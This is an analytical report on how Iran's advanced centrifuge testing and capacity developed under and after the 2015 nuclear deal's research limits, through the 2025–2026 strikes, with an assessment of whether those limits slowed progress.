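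The amount of uranium gas that Iran put through its test machines roughly shows how fast the research grew. Iran used about 54 kilograms in four months of 2009, 74 kilograms in three and a half months of 2010, and 461 kilograms in three months of 2013. The daily rate rose about elevenfold in four years, and the two full cascades probably account for much of the increase.

The IR-8 arrived last. In early December 2013, days after concluding the interim deal, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to install one, and within two weeks it had put an empty casing in the pilot plant. In October 2014 inspectors found a rotor inside, but the machine still lacked the connections it needed to run. Voûte and Lincy suggest that Iran hurried to install a partial machine so that the interim deal would allow work on the model. This is plausible because the deal let Iran continue only its "current" research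 practices, and an installed casing would have helped Iran argue that work on the IR-8 was one of them.

### Under the limits

On 28 January 2017 Iran's nuclear organisation announced the first test of the IR-8 with uranium. Its statement, AEOI (2017), attributed the test to the supreme leader's guidance on "unrestricted" research and also cited Iran's commitments under the deal. World Nuclear News reported that three years of mechanical tests came first. Those tests must have begun at about the time the empty casing appeared at Natanz, so Iran probably ran the early ones on another machine elsewhere.

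Iran made little further progress on the IR-8 while it observed the limits, testing only one machine, with interruptions. The R&D plan allowed it to test three together from December 2018, but it was still testing only one in May 2019, and on 7 and 8 September inspectors found no IR-8 in the pilot plant.

The IR-6 also stayed at about the same stage. In August 2013, before the interim deal, Iran had twelve machines in place. In May 2019 it had 33 installed but was testing only up to ten with uranium, no more than it could have tested in 2013.

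Iran still had its IR-2m and IR-4 machines in storage, so when it stopped observing the limits, it could return to the two models it knew best without building them first.

### The steps of September 2019

The research limits were the third set that Iran abandoned. According to the Arms Control Association (2022), Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium on 1 July 2019 and the limit on enrichment level later that month. On 5 September, President Rouhani announced that Iran's commitments on research and development would be "completely removed" by the next day.

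Two days after his speech, inspectors found 22 IR-4 machines, one IR-5, 30 IR-6 machines and three of the IR-6s model installed or being installed in the pilot plant. The IAEA reported that Iran had prepared the installed machines for uranium but was not yet feeding any into them. The number of IR-4 machines had doubled since May, while the number of IR-6 machines was slightly lower. The three IR-6s machines were new, and the deal had not allowed uranium in that model.

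Iran's changes to the pipework mattered more than these numbers. On 8 September it told the agency it would reinstall the pipework on lines 4 and 5 for the two cascades it had removed to comply with the deal, one of 164 IR-4 machines and one of 164 IR-2m machines. It also said it would change the pipes on four research lines so it could collect enriched uranium instead of mixing the streams back together. By the end of that day, inspectors had confirmed the change on two of the lines.

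The welded pipes had been the deal's physical barrier between research and production. Iran removed that barrier on two lines within three days of Rouhani's speech. The barrier had ensured that inspectors would notice its removal, but it could not delay Iran for long.

Within weeks, Iran declared two new variants of the IR-8, the IR-8s and IR-8B, and soon began testing them. In November 2019 it showed visiting Iranian journalists an IR-9, for which officials claimed a capacity of 40 to 50 SWU a year, about twice their claim for the IR-8. Under the deal, Iran would have needed the Joint Commission's approval even to build a prototype of any of the three. Iran also brought back the old IR-3 for small tests. By February 2021 it was feeding uranium into a single IR-9. The IR-9's claimed capacity is only a design figure, and Iran had not yet shown that several IR-9s could run together.

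Iran made its fastest progress with the IR-6. Voûte and Lincy trace the test cascade through the agency's reports:

| Date | IR-6 machines in the largest cascade | What the R&D plan would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 10 | Roughly 10 |
| Early 2020 | 72 | Roughly 10 |
| June 2020 | 135 | Roughly 20 |
| August 2021 | 164 | Roughly 20 |

Iran had a full IR-6 cascade at least six years before July 2027, when the plan would first have let it run one.

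### From testing to production

In November 2020 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed its first IR-2m cascade for production at the main Natanz plant. Later that month, assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and in December Iran enacted a law requiring its nuclear organisation to install and operate 1,000 IR-2m machines within three months and to install 1,000 IR-6 machines by the end of 2021.

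By August 2021 Iran had 1,044 IR-2m machines in six cascades at the main plant, five of which were running. It had therefore reached the target for that model, though probably late. It fell well short on the IR-6. In November 2021 it had 189 at Fordow, in one nearly full cascade and one barely started, and the test cascade at Natanz had held another 164 that summer. Together that is about 350, roughly a third of the target.

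The difference is probably because Iran already owned enough IR-2m machines and only had to move them back into the production hall, whereas it had to build most of the IR-6 machines. At the rate Salehi claimed in 2018, his new rotor factory would have made the rotors for 1,000 machines in 17 days. Either the factory ran far below that rate or something else held Iran back, such as a shortage of other components or the attack on the Karaj workshop in June 2021. Iran may also have had finished machines that it had not installed, but inspectors could no longer check this.

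Iran put its better centrifuge models to their most sensitive use before it had large numbers of them. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapon grade, at the pilot plant, using one cascade of IR-4 machines and one of IR-6 machines. By August those cascades held 153 and 164 machines respectively. Another two cascades, with a total of 348 IR-4 machines, were producing low-enriched uranium in the main plant.

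Voûte and Lincy took the move to production as a sign that Iran was confident in the machines. They said that domestic politics and a wish for bargaining power might also have influenced the timing, and the December law makes that likely. The Arms Control Association thought the number of designs under test in early 2022 suggested that Iran had not yet chosen a successor to the IR-1. Both readings are reasonable, because a government can deploy a model that works well enough while its engineers look for a better one.

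The IR-6 reached the main plant at Natanz in the summer of 2022. Iran had finished installing three cascades there by early August, according to the IAEA's *Iran Completes Installation of Three IR-6 Cascades at Natanz* (2022). By the end of the month, two were producing uranium enriched to up to 5 percent, Crisis Group reported, citing the agency's updates.

### The last verified count

The last verified count of Iran's centrifuges comes from inspectors' visits to the Natanz plants on 27 May 2025 and Fordow on 28 May, about two weeks before the first attacks.

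The IAEA counts most of the machines by the cascade. A full cascade of advanced centrifuges in these plants has up to about 174 machines, so the number of each model can be estimated. For the IR-1 cascades in the main plant, the table below uses the deal's average of about 169 machines. The capacity figures use the Institute for Science and International Security's 2021 estimates for the advanced models (3.67, 3.3 and 5.25 SWU a year) and 0.9 SWU for the IR-1. The table excludes small test groups.

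| Model | Machines installed | Machines running | Capacity installed (SWU per year) | Capacity running (SWU per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 7,100 | about 7,100 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| IR-2m | about 7,000 | about 5,600 | 25,500 | 20,400 |
| IR-4 | about 4,300 | about 2,400 | 14,300 | 8,000 |
| IR-6 | about 3,100 | about 2,400 | 16,400 | 12,800 |
| Total | about 21,500 | about 17,500 | about 63,000 | about 48,000 |

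The Institute's higher 2016 estimates would raise the installed total to about 69,000 SWU. But the agency reports its machine counts as maximums, and any broken centrifuges would lower the real capacity.

Even with that uncertainty, Iran's capacity was at least twelve times that of the plant the deal allowed, and advanced models provided about 90 percent of Iran's total. That capacity was more than four times what the Institute expected under the R&D plan at the end of year 13, in January 2029. The idle cascades alone, at about 15,000 SWU, would have exceeded the Institute's figure. Iran had also reached a third of Khamenei's goal of 190,000 SWU.

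Most of the growth in Iran's advanced centrifuges came after 2021. The Institute counted roughly 2,100 in November of that year, and by May 2025 there were almost seven times as many. The IR-2m was the most numerous model, with 39 cascades in the main plant. Iran put more than half of its IR-6 machines at Fordow.

Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, two cascades at Fordow produced roughly nine tenths of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, which is near weapon grade. The cascades contained about 350 IR-6 centrifuges, only 2 percent of the centrifuges Iran was then running. They could produce this much because in December 2024 Iran had started feeding them uranium already enriched to 20 percent, so other machines had done most of the enrichment work. Fordow's output of 60 percent material rose to more than 34 kilograms a month.

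Iran planned to increase the number of IR-4 cascades in the main plant from the 23 it had completed to 30, and the number of IR-6 cascades at Fordow from 10 to 16. In November 2024 it had told the agency about 18 new lines for the pilot plant in a hall of the main plant. Three were for testing anything from single machines to full cascades. The other 15 were "R&D production lines" for intermediate and full cascades, which would also make low-enriched uranium. By May 2025, five of these production lines had full cascades, but Iran had not yet installed the single cascade of 1,152 IR-6 machines that it had also announced in November.

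The research lines had also become small producers of enriched uranium. In about three months, the three original lines for small and intermediate cascades produced 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to up to 2 percent. This was far less than the main plant's 2,671 kilograms of gas enriched to up to 5 percent, but the deal had not allowed Iran to accumulate any enriched uranium from research.

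On these lines and in the new hall, Iran was testing some models in many groups at once and others hardly at all:

- It had a group of 88 IR-2m machines and several smaller groups of IR-4 and IR-6 machines, along with six single IR-4 machines and eight single IR-6 machines.
- The IR-5 had reached a group of 19, and the IR-6s model a group of 20.
- The IR-7, IR-8, IR-8B and IR-9 were each still at one machine.

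The IR-8's position is the most surprising of these, because Iran had first fed uranium into an IR-8 more than eight years earlier and had been free of the deal's schedule for well over five years. That schedule would have let Iran test up to 30 IR-8s together from July 2024.

### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its treaty-based safeguards agreement, which requires it to account for its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and the attacks lasted until 24 June, according to the IAEA (2025). Reuters reported that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the two enrichment plants at Natanz and the one at Fordow.

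No outsider can say how many centrifuges survived. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left the country by the end of the month. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could provide no information on Iran's centrifuge inventory, or on whether Iran was still making and testing centrifuges. The May 2025 count covers only machines installed in the declared plants, not any in storage.

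The agency could estimate the uranium more precisely. On 13 June 2025, Iran had about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors have not been able to determine where the uranium is now. In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it believed a significant amount of the 60 percent uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance.

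On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran stopped implementing the agreement after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to *IAEA passes resolution demanding access to Iran’s bombed nuclear sites*. Tehran formally declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted a resolution on Iran.

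### The legal position after the deal

When UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, six Security Council resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 took effect again. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activities, including research. Formally, a complete ban replaced the deal's limits on centrifuge testing, which Iran had long since stopped observing.

Iran does not accept that the ban applies. At a meeting of the IAEA's board in 2026, after the second round of attacks, it issued a joint statement with China and Russia arguing that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, as Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* reported. The resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), did provide for its own termination on that date. But that provision settles the matter only if the return of sanctions three weeks earlier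 was invalid, because otherwise the older resolutions were already back in force. The IAEA's board considers the return valid and has instructed the agency to report on all six older resolutions.

### The programme in late 2026

On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. The agency stopped its verification work once more. In early June its inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had no access to any enrichment plants.

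Later that month, the United States and Iran signed an initial deal to end the war, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). US officials who had read the draft to journalists said it required Iran, at minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. In return, the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The two sides left the other nuclear questions to further talks.

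By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed plants, and the agency's concern had shifted towards a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had never seen. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. In a confidential report of 13 November, seen by Reuters, the agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

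Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, which were among the targets in June 2025, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that the plant's location and status remained unknown. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to" attack. The agency then offered to examine the design information at the nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. Damage to the tunnels would not have prevented such a meeting, so the attacks alone are a weaker explanation for Iran's failure to allow it.

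At the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Two days later, webindia123 described the talks with Washington as deadlocked over Iran's uranium stockpile (*Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not send the uranium abroad under any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

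## Whether the limits slowed improvement

The deal barely slowed Iran's design of new centrifuges, but it probably contributed to a delay of several years in testing the first full cascade of IR-6s. It also kept Iran's installed capacity low for as long as Iran complied, though it did much less to stop Iran from preparing to expand that capacity.

US negotiators had never claimed the deal would stop design work. In April 2015, Moniz told reporters that for ten years Iran would do no research "at the scale you need to deploy a machine", according to briefing excerpts in The Iran Primer. In a Department of Energy statement a few days earlier, he had promised that Iran's research would be "significantly limited relative to their current activity and plans".

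The table compares Iran's progress before, during and after the limits. Most counts come from IAEA reports. The upper figure of 15 IR-6s is Albright's, and the total for November 2021 comes from the 2021 survey by the Institute for Science and International Security.

| Period | Advanced models first tested with uranium | Largest group of one advanced model tested with uranium | Advanced centrifuges installed at the end |
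|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to November 2013 | 6 or 7 | 164 (IR-2m and IR-4) | about 1,360 |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | 1 (IR-8) | 10 to 15 (IR-6) | 46 |
| September 2019 to November 2021 | at least 5 | 164 (IR-6) | about 2,100 |

### New designs

In November 2019, two months after Iran dropped the research limits, Salehi said that the country had 15 types of new-generation centrifuge, up from 5 before the deal, and that it had made some of them in the previous two months. Iran Watch reproduced his statement in *Dr. Salehi Describes Advanced Nuclear Industry Achievements* (2019). The Institute counted seven types beyond the seven that the deal had allowed. It inferred that Iran had kept developing centrifuges while the deal was in force, and had secretly sped up development by the time the United States withdrew in May 2018, if not before.

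Continued development is plausible because the deal did not restrict computer simulation. Salehi said that Iran's engineers had lacked proper software when they designed the IR-8. By 2019 they had written about 200,000 lines of code to simulate the gas and 90,000 to simulate the rotor. Iran's ability to design centrifuges therefore seems to have grown while it needed permission to build new prototypes.

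The evidence for secret construction is weaker. Salehi said in early November 2019 that Iran had unveiled a prototype IR-9 and would have a second in two to three months, according to MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media. If Iran could build an IR-9 that quickly from a finished design, it could have built the first one after Rouhani lifted the limits on 5 September. Iran may still have made parts or tools earlier, but the fact that new models appeared within weeks doesn't prove it.

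The number of models is also a poor measure of progress. The Institute thought Iran was developing far too many for a commercial programme, and that some of the longest machines were meant mainly to impress Iranians. Salehi said the IR-9 was at least ten years from mass production. In May 2025, inspectors still found only one machine each of the IR-7, IR-8, IR-8B and IR-9. The ban on unapproved prototypes may have delayed some of these models by a few years, but they contributed almost nothing to Iran's capacity in 2025.

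### Large cascades

The case that the limits slowed improvement rests mainly on the difference between testing a few centrifuges and running a production cascade. Joseph (2015) made this argument in *Jofi Joseph on the Iran Deal*, just after the Lausanne framework. Joseph, who had worked on Iran in the US government from 2011 to 2013, predicted that Iran would make only "incremental progress" on its advanced models without production-scale cascades, because its scientists had always struggled to move from the laboratory to a plant. He thought running old IR-1s would teach them nothing more, so the programme's modernisation would suffer a "lost decade".

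Joseph also described an option that the US government had once been ready to accept, in which Iran could have chosen its own mix of centrifuge models as long as their total capacity stayed below a fixed ceiling in SWU. This would have protected the one-year breakout time just as well at first. However, Iran could have used its production plant to perfect the better machines, and it would have been far ahead when the ceiling expired.

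Iran's experience with the IR-1 supports Joseph's view of how centrifuges improve. The average IR-1 produced about 0.5 SWU a year at the start of 2009 and more than 0.9 in 2010, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iranian Centrifuge Advances*. Thousands of the machines were already operating when Iran made this improvement. Salehi said in a January 2019 interview, translated by MEMRI, that 40 percent of the IR-1s had once disintegrated and that the rate had since fallen below 1 percent. He gave no period for either rate, so the figures are hard to compare with others. He expected the same trouble with the IR-8 if Iran built it in large numbers too soon.

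The IR-6's history fits the argument fairly well. Iran tested it with uranium in small groups, usually of about ten, from 2013 until at least the spring of 2019. Salehi later said, in the statement reproduced by Iran Watch, that Iran had started a chain of 20 in April 2019, although the IAEA counted no more than ten IR-6s being tested with uranium at the end of May. A US State Department speech that September, published in New Paradigms Forum's *The Strategic Logic of U.S. Iran Policy*, accused Iran of testing far more IR-6s than the deal allowed even before it renounced the research limits. But a chain of 20 was still far smaller than a full cascade. In April 2021, Salehi announced that a chain of 164 had started up, The Jewish Press reported.

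The IR-2m gives a rough idea of how long the IR-6 would have taken to develop without limits. Iran needed between 29 and 33 months to get from feeding uranium into single IR-2ms to completing a full cascade. With the IR-6, it started feeding single machines by February 2013 and completed a full cascade between April and August 2021, more than eight years later. For almost six of those years, Iran was observing either the interim deal or the final one. Excluding that period, the IR-6 took about 28 to 32 months, nearly the same as the IR-2m.

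If Iran had developed the IR-6 without interruption at the IR-2m's pace, it would have had a full cascade of them by about the end of 2015. At the pace of the IR-4, which took more than four years, it would have had one by mid-2017. On these estimates, the two agreements together would have delayed the IR-6 by roughly four to five and a half years. A little over two years of the standstill came under the interim deal, before the limits in Annex I took effect.

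This comparison suggests a delay of years but is too weak to establish how many, and the close match between the IR-2m and the IR-6 is partly luck. There are only two earlier models, and one took almost twice as long as the other. The IR-2m was also developed from drawings and parts that Khan's network had supplied, as Voûte and Lincy describe, so its engineers may have had an easier start. Many of the dates are when inspectors reported a stage, which may be months after Iran reached it. Subtracting the restricted years also assumes that Iran learned nothing from running ten IR-6s in those years, which is surely wrong.

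Something other than the deal was holding back the IR-8. Salehi said in January 2019 that Iran had been testing one for five years, "day and night". The R&D plan had allowed Iran to move to three machines the month before, but it did not. It was still testing only one in 2025, long after it had dropped the limits. Salehi admitted to "many problems" with the machine, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Iran Continues with its Nuclear Activities Unabated*. A cap on the size of test groups can delay a machine only if it is ready for a larger group. The IR-6 was probably close to that point in 2016, but the IR-8 was not.

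Some critics overestimated the IR-8 for this reason. In January 2017, Heinonen wrote in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Ensuring Iran’s Enrichment R&D is for Peaceful Purposes* that Iran, at its current rate of testing, could have a demonstration plant in three or four years. His calculation assumed 1,000 IR-8s that together had three times the capacity of the IR-1s Iran was then running. By early 2021, Iran had a great deal of new capacity, none of it from IR-8s.

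Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator who supported the deal, also made a prediction that proved partly wrong. In Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal* (2015), he called the research limits "highly restrictive" and expected that Iran would need more research after year 10 before it could deploy advanced centrifuges in significant numbers. The limits ended early, and Iran was already using IR-6s to make 60 percent enriched uranium in April 2021, the same month that Salehi announced the first full cascade.

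This haste seems to have hurt the performance of Iran's centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, found that the IR-6 was less reliable than most observers assumed. In production it achieved about two thirds of the output they had expected and about half of its theoretical output. The Institute had estimated the IR-6's output at 5.25 SWU a year in 2021. Two thirds of that is about 3.5 SWU, slightly less than its estimate for the older IR-2m. Albright and Burkhard suspected either design problems or a lack of good components. Both are usually found by running full cascades for long periods, which Iran had not been able to do before 2019. Einhorn therefore correctly expected the IR-6 to need more work, but he wrongly assumed that Iran would do that work before putting the machine into production.

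### Production capacity

The limits most obviously reduced the number of advanced centrifuges Iran had installed, from about 1,360 to a few dozen. Iran had six cascades of IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant in August 2013, and it took eight years to get back to that number. But five of the six were enriching uranium by August 2021, and none had been in 2013. Iran more than doubled the number of IR-2ms only in 2022, according to Davenport's *Iran in 2022*.

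Similarly, the Institute calculated in late 2021 that Iran's total enrichment capacity had still not exceeded its level before the deal. Salehi had claimed in April that capacity was 16,500 SWU, up from 13,000 in 2013. But in November 2019 he had put the figure before the deal at 11,000, so his numbers are only a rough guide.

The case that the limits did little is stronger for Iran's ability to build centrifuges. The Institute concluded that the deal had not reduced how fast Iran could build and install advanced centrifuges once Iran dropped the limits. Iran announced a new centre for producing centrifuges in June 2018, while still observing the limits, SpaceWar reported. Salehi said the centre would not assemble machines immediately. In September 2019, within three weeks of Rouhani's speech, the IAEA reported that advanced centrifuges at Natanz were accumulating enriched uranium or ready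 to do so, according to AFP's *Iran uses advanced centrifuges in new nuclear deal breach* (2019).

Much of this early growth came from centrifuges that Iran already had. In November 2019, Salehi boasted of adding 2,660 SWU in two months. Iran had announced that it would reinstall two old test cascades, one with 164 IR-2ms and the other with 164 IR-4s. These would account for about 60 percent of the increase if each machine produced the 5 SWU that Iran claims. By November 2021 Iran had about 2,100 advanced centrifuges in place, but more than 1,300 of them could have come from storage, since Iran had that many IR-2ms and IR-4s when it entered the deal. Iran may therefore have needed to build only seven or eight hundred new ones in just over two years.

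The rapid construction came later, between November 2021 and May 2025, when Iran added more than 12,000 advanced centrifuges, or about 3,500 a year, not counting replacements for broken ones. It began more than two years after Iran abandoned the research limits, so those limits can explain little of its timing. A large enough assembly line and a political decision to fill the plants seem to have mattered more.

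The parties chose to store the IR-2ms instead of destroying them, and that choice sped up Iran's recovery more than anything Iran learned in its permitted tests. The Institute calls the return of the IR-2m a "build-back" and the expansion of the IR-4 and IR-6 a "build-up". The distinction is useful because reinstalling stored centrifuges gives almost no evidence about whether research limits work.

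### Whether the schedule matched Iran's own pace

Salehi argued that the limits had not delayed Iran because the testing would have taken just as long without them. In the interview translated by MEMRI, he said that the time set aside for research was "the same time we would have normally needed" to reach mass production. A week earlier, he had said that the Europeans took eight years to develop a centrifuge and that Iran took ten. Crisis Group quotes him as saying that the restrictions had no "significant effect" on the speed of Iran's nuclear development.

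He was already giving this timetable when the parties concluded the deal. The Mail & Guardian's *Iran’s long-term nuclear ambitions survive deal* (2015) cited his estimate at that time that the new centrifuges would take "eight to 10 years". In January 2015, almost three months before the Lausanne framework, he was talking about what Iran could develop within eight years, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran Nuclear Chief Reveals Gaps With P5+1* (2015). Iran's own planning may have influenced the deal's dates.

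But Salehi also contradicted himself. He said in a television interview, quoted in Bloomberg's *Science, Politics on Show as Iran's Nuclear Chief Dons Lab Coat*, that "we could fly ahead" with enrichment if there were no deal. In November 2019 he said that Iran was running 30 IR-6s about four years early, and in 2021 that the full cascade had come seven or eight years early, though by the R&D plan's dates it was a little over six. Iran could not have run so far ahead of the plan if the plan had matched its natural pace.

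His audience helps explain the difference. In early 2019 he was defending a deal he had helped negotiate against conservatives who attacked the government for staying in it, so he had good reason to say that Iran had given up nothing. By November Iran was pressuring Europe, which gave him good reason to emphasise how fast Iran could move.

The record supports his claim for the IR-8 but not for the IR-6. The IR-8 was still at a single machine more than eleven years after its casing arrived at Natanz. But Israel National News reported that Salehi told Press TV in 2014 that advanced centrifuges would need to run for "probably two years" before Iran could be sure they performed well enough. Iran was already running small cascades of IR-6s by then, so by that estimate it needed far less than a decade. Kamalvandi also said that Iran's negotiators at Lausanne had "fought for days" over each model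 from the IR-5 to the IR-8, which they would have had little reason to do if the limits only described what Iran was going to do anyway.

### Other causes

Sanctions and import controls are another possible explanation for slow progress. Voûte and Lincy conclude that these measures slowed Iran's centrifuge work, but by less and less as Iran learned to make more of what it needed. The Institute thinks that Iran had trouble importing materials for the IR-2m but was better at evading controls on those for the IR-4 and IR-6, which may have influenced its choice of models.

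However, the timing is wrong for sanctions to explain the standstill of 2016 to 2019. Iran had sanctions relief for most of that period, yet its IR-6 test groups stayed small. Testing grew fastest after the United States had restored its sanctions. A shortage of money doesn't fit the timing either. Salehi recalled that before the deal Iran's tankers had stopped and its oil exports had fallen below a million barrels a day. It's unclear how much changes in oil income affected the centrifuge budget, but Iran could probably afford centrifuge research more easily in 2017 than in 2020.

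Sabotage slowed Iran both before and after the limits. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, set back the IR-1 plant in 2010. Average output fell from above 0.9 SWU to about 0.6 and stayed low for a year and a half, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Iran was assembling its first full IR-2m cascade during that period, so Iran's pace before the limits may have been slower than normal. In 2020, sabotage wrecked the centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz, which was built to assemble a few thousand or more machines a year. The Institute estimated that Iran's capacity then fell to several hundred. Production fell again after the attack at Karaj in June 2021 and recovered by November at the latest, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2022) reported. Without these attacks, the contrast between the years under the limits and the years after them would probably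 have been larger.

The US withdrawal in May 2018 is harder to account for because it changed what Iran wanted. Until then, Iran had a reason to keep its programme small. After losing most of the deal's benefits, it wanted to show that the withdrawal would have consequences. The programme's growth since 2019 therefore reflects a decision to build quickly under pressure. It might have grown much more slowly if the deal had run its full course, or if there had been no deal and so no withdrawal to retaliate against.

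Iran has also used centrifuges as bargaining leverage, which gives it a reason to install machines before its engineers have finished developing them, as it seems to have done with the IR-6. The number installed is therefore an unreliable measure of technical progress. When Iran announced almost 1,570 new advanced centrifuges in August 2022, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Iran’s Latest Advanced Centrifuge Deployment*, thought the announcement might be partly a "scare tactic" to influence the talks on reviving the deal. In February 2026, Iran's proposal to the United States included up to 30 cascades of IR-6s after a pause of several years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*.

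The same doubt applies to the years before the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center observed that Iran had installed close to 11,000 centrifuges in the two years before the interim deal but switched on few of them. In 2019 Salehi asked why Iran had left the IR-2ms idle, but declined to answer. If Iran did so partly because it was preparing to negotiate, its 2013 installation rate is too high to use as a normal pace.

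### Why the same growth supports opposite conclusions

Iran's advanced centrifuge program stayed flat under the limits and expanded rapidly once Iran stopped observing them. Supporters can cite this as evidence that the limits had held the program back, while critics can cite the rapid expansion as a sign that Iran had used those years to prepare. The Institute makes both arguments in a single summary, attributing a "lull of three years" to the limits but also presenting the speed of the recovery as proof that they did not reduce Iran's ability to expand.

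The two conclusions are compatible, partly because they use different comparisons. Supporters compare the deal with no deal, in which case Iran might have filled all eighteen of its planned IR-2m cascades within a few years of 2013. The Institute compares it with a complete halt or moratorium on centrifuge research, which it considers the only real limit. It sees the move from single machines to small cascades as the step to block, but the deal allowed Iran to do this with the IR-6 from the first day. Albright (2015) had also warned the US Senate that when the limits expired, Iran would have more advanced centrifuges and a much shorter breakout time.

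Evidence could settle the disagreement about how prepared Iran was in September 2019. If small tests had taught Iran most of what it needed, its first large cascades should have worked about as well as expected. Albright and Burkhard's results for the IR-6 suggest that they did not, although poor components could have caused the same shortfall. Iran's failure records would help identify the cause. Failures that appeared only in large groups of centrifuges would show that the limits had kept Iran from learning something important, while a run of badly made parts would suggest poor manufacturing.

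The pace of growth is less informative about whether Iran had stockpiled parts. A stockpile would probably have led to a burst of new machines followed by a slowdown. The IR-6 test cascade did grow from 30 machines in November 2019 to 135 in June 2020, then took until spring 2021 to reach 164. But the assembly centre was sabotaged at almost exactly the time the slowdown began, so either the sabotage or a depleted stockpile could explain it.

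An inventory of parts would be better evidence. The IAEA monitored Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows until February 2021, so its records should show how many IR-6 rotors Iran could have assembled when the research limits ended in September 2019, and how many it made afterwards. If Iran already had several hundred spare sets of parts, that would support the critics. If it made nearly all of them later, the limits had restrained production as well as testing. The IAEA has not published these figures, and they would not include parts from undeclared workshops.

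## Whether the limits could be restored after 2019

Iran could have reversed most of its breaches of the deal by shipping enriched uranium abroad or diluting it, and by destroying its extra centrifuges or putting them back into storage, with inspectors checking each step. But its engineers had learned from their tests, and no agreement could take that knowledge away. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, quotes Grossi, the IAEA's head, as saying "once you know how to do stuff, you know".

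The old testing schedule had lost much of its purpose for the IR-6. If Iran had returned to the R&D plan in early 2022, it would have gone back to testing roughly 20 IR-6s together after already running 164. But the schedule could still have slowed further learning. Iran was still testing the IR-8 one machine at a time, and it had run full IR-6 cascades for only about a year, which is too short to establish how reliable they are. Voûte and Lincy therefore called only "some increase" in Iran's capability permanent, and they expected that increase to grow as long as development continued.

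### The talks of 2021 and 2022

Talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, three months after Joe Biden became US president. The United States took part indirectly because it had left the deal. American and European negotiators agreed that Iran's breakout time must again be at least a year, according to Axios' *Vienna nuclear talks hit a snag over Iran's centrifuges* (2021). They disagreed with Iran about whether it could keep using its new centrifuges and, if not, whether it had to send them abroad or could store them disconnected in Iran. By early May, the working group on sanctions had made real progress, but the one on nuclear limits had made almost none.

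Mehdi, a reporter for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, cited reports that the United States and its European allies wanted Iran to destroy the IR-4, IR-6 and IR-9 machines it had recently installed at Natanz. Iran refused. By June the parties had a draft that was 70 to 80 percent complete, but the talks then stopped until late November, after Iran had elected a new president, Ebrahim Raisi. When they resumed, European diplomats still considered the advanced centrifuges a crucial sticking point (Prentis 2021, *European diplomats*). Iran's new chief negotiator said everything in the draft could be renegotiated.

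Two weeks later Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Iran could transfer the centrifuges abroad, destroy them, or store them at home under IAEA seal. Sinaiee (2021), in *Russian Envoy Opens Lid On Iran Nuclear Talks*, reports that he called the issue "acute" but thought the parties could agree on any of these options. The choice would affect how quickly Iran could restore its centrifuges if it left the deal. It could start reinstalling sealed machines within days of deciding to leave, but it would have to build new ones to replace any that had been destroyed.

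By then the US government had privately given up on restoring a one-year breakout time. Its officials compared several scenarios in the autumn of 2021 and concluded that any realistic deal would leave Iran with a breakout time of much less than twelve months. The Wall Street Journal reported this in February 2022, and Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sees Iran's Nuclear Program as Too Advanced to Restore Key Goal* (2022) summarises the story. The officials did not give a number of months. According to a longer version of the story on Energy Bulletin, the breakout time would depend on what Iran did with its uranium, its centrifuges and its capacity to make more centrifuges. Some former officials warned that a breakout time under six months could leave the United States too little time to respond.

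Einhorn, the former US negotiator, told the newspaper that a restored deal could not compensate for Iran's "increased knowledge and experience". But he thought six months would be enough time to respond to an open breakout, by military means if necessary, according to Iran International's *US Officials*.

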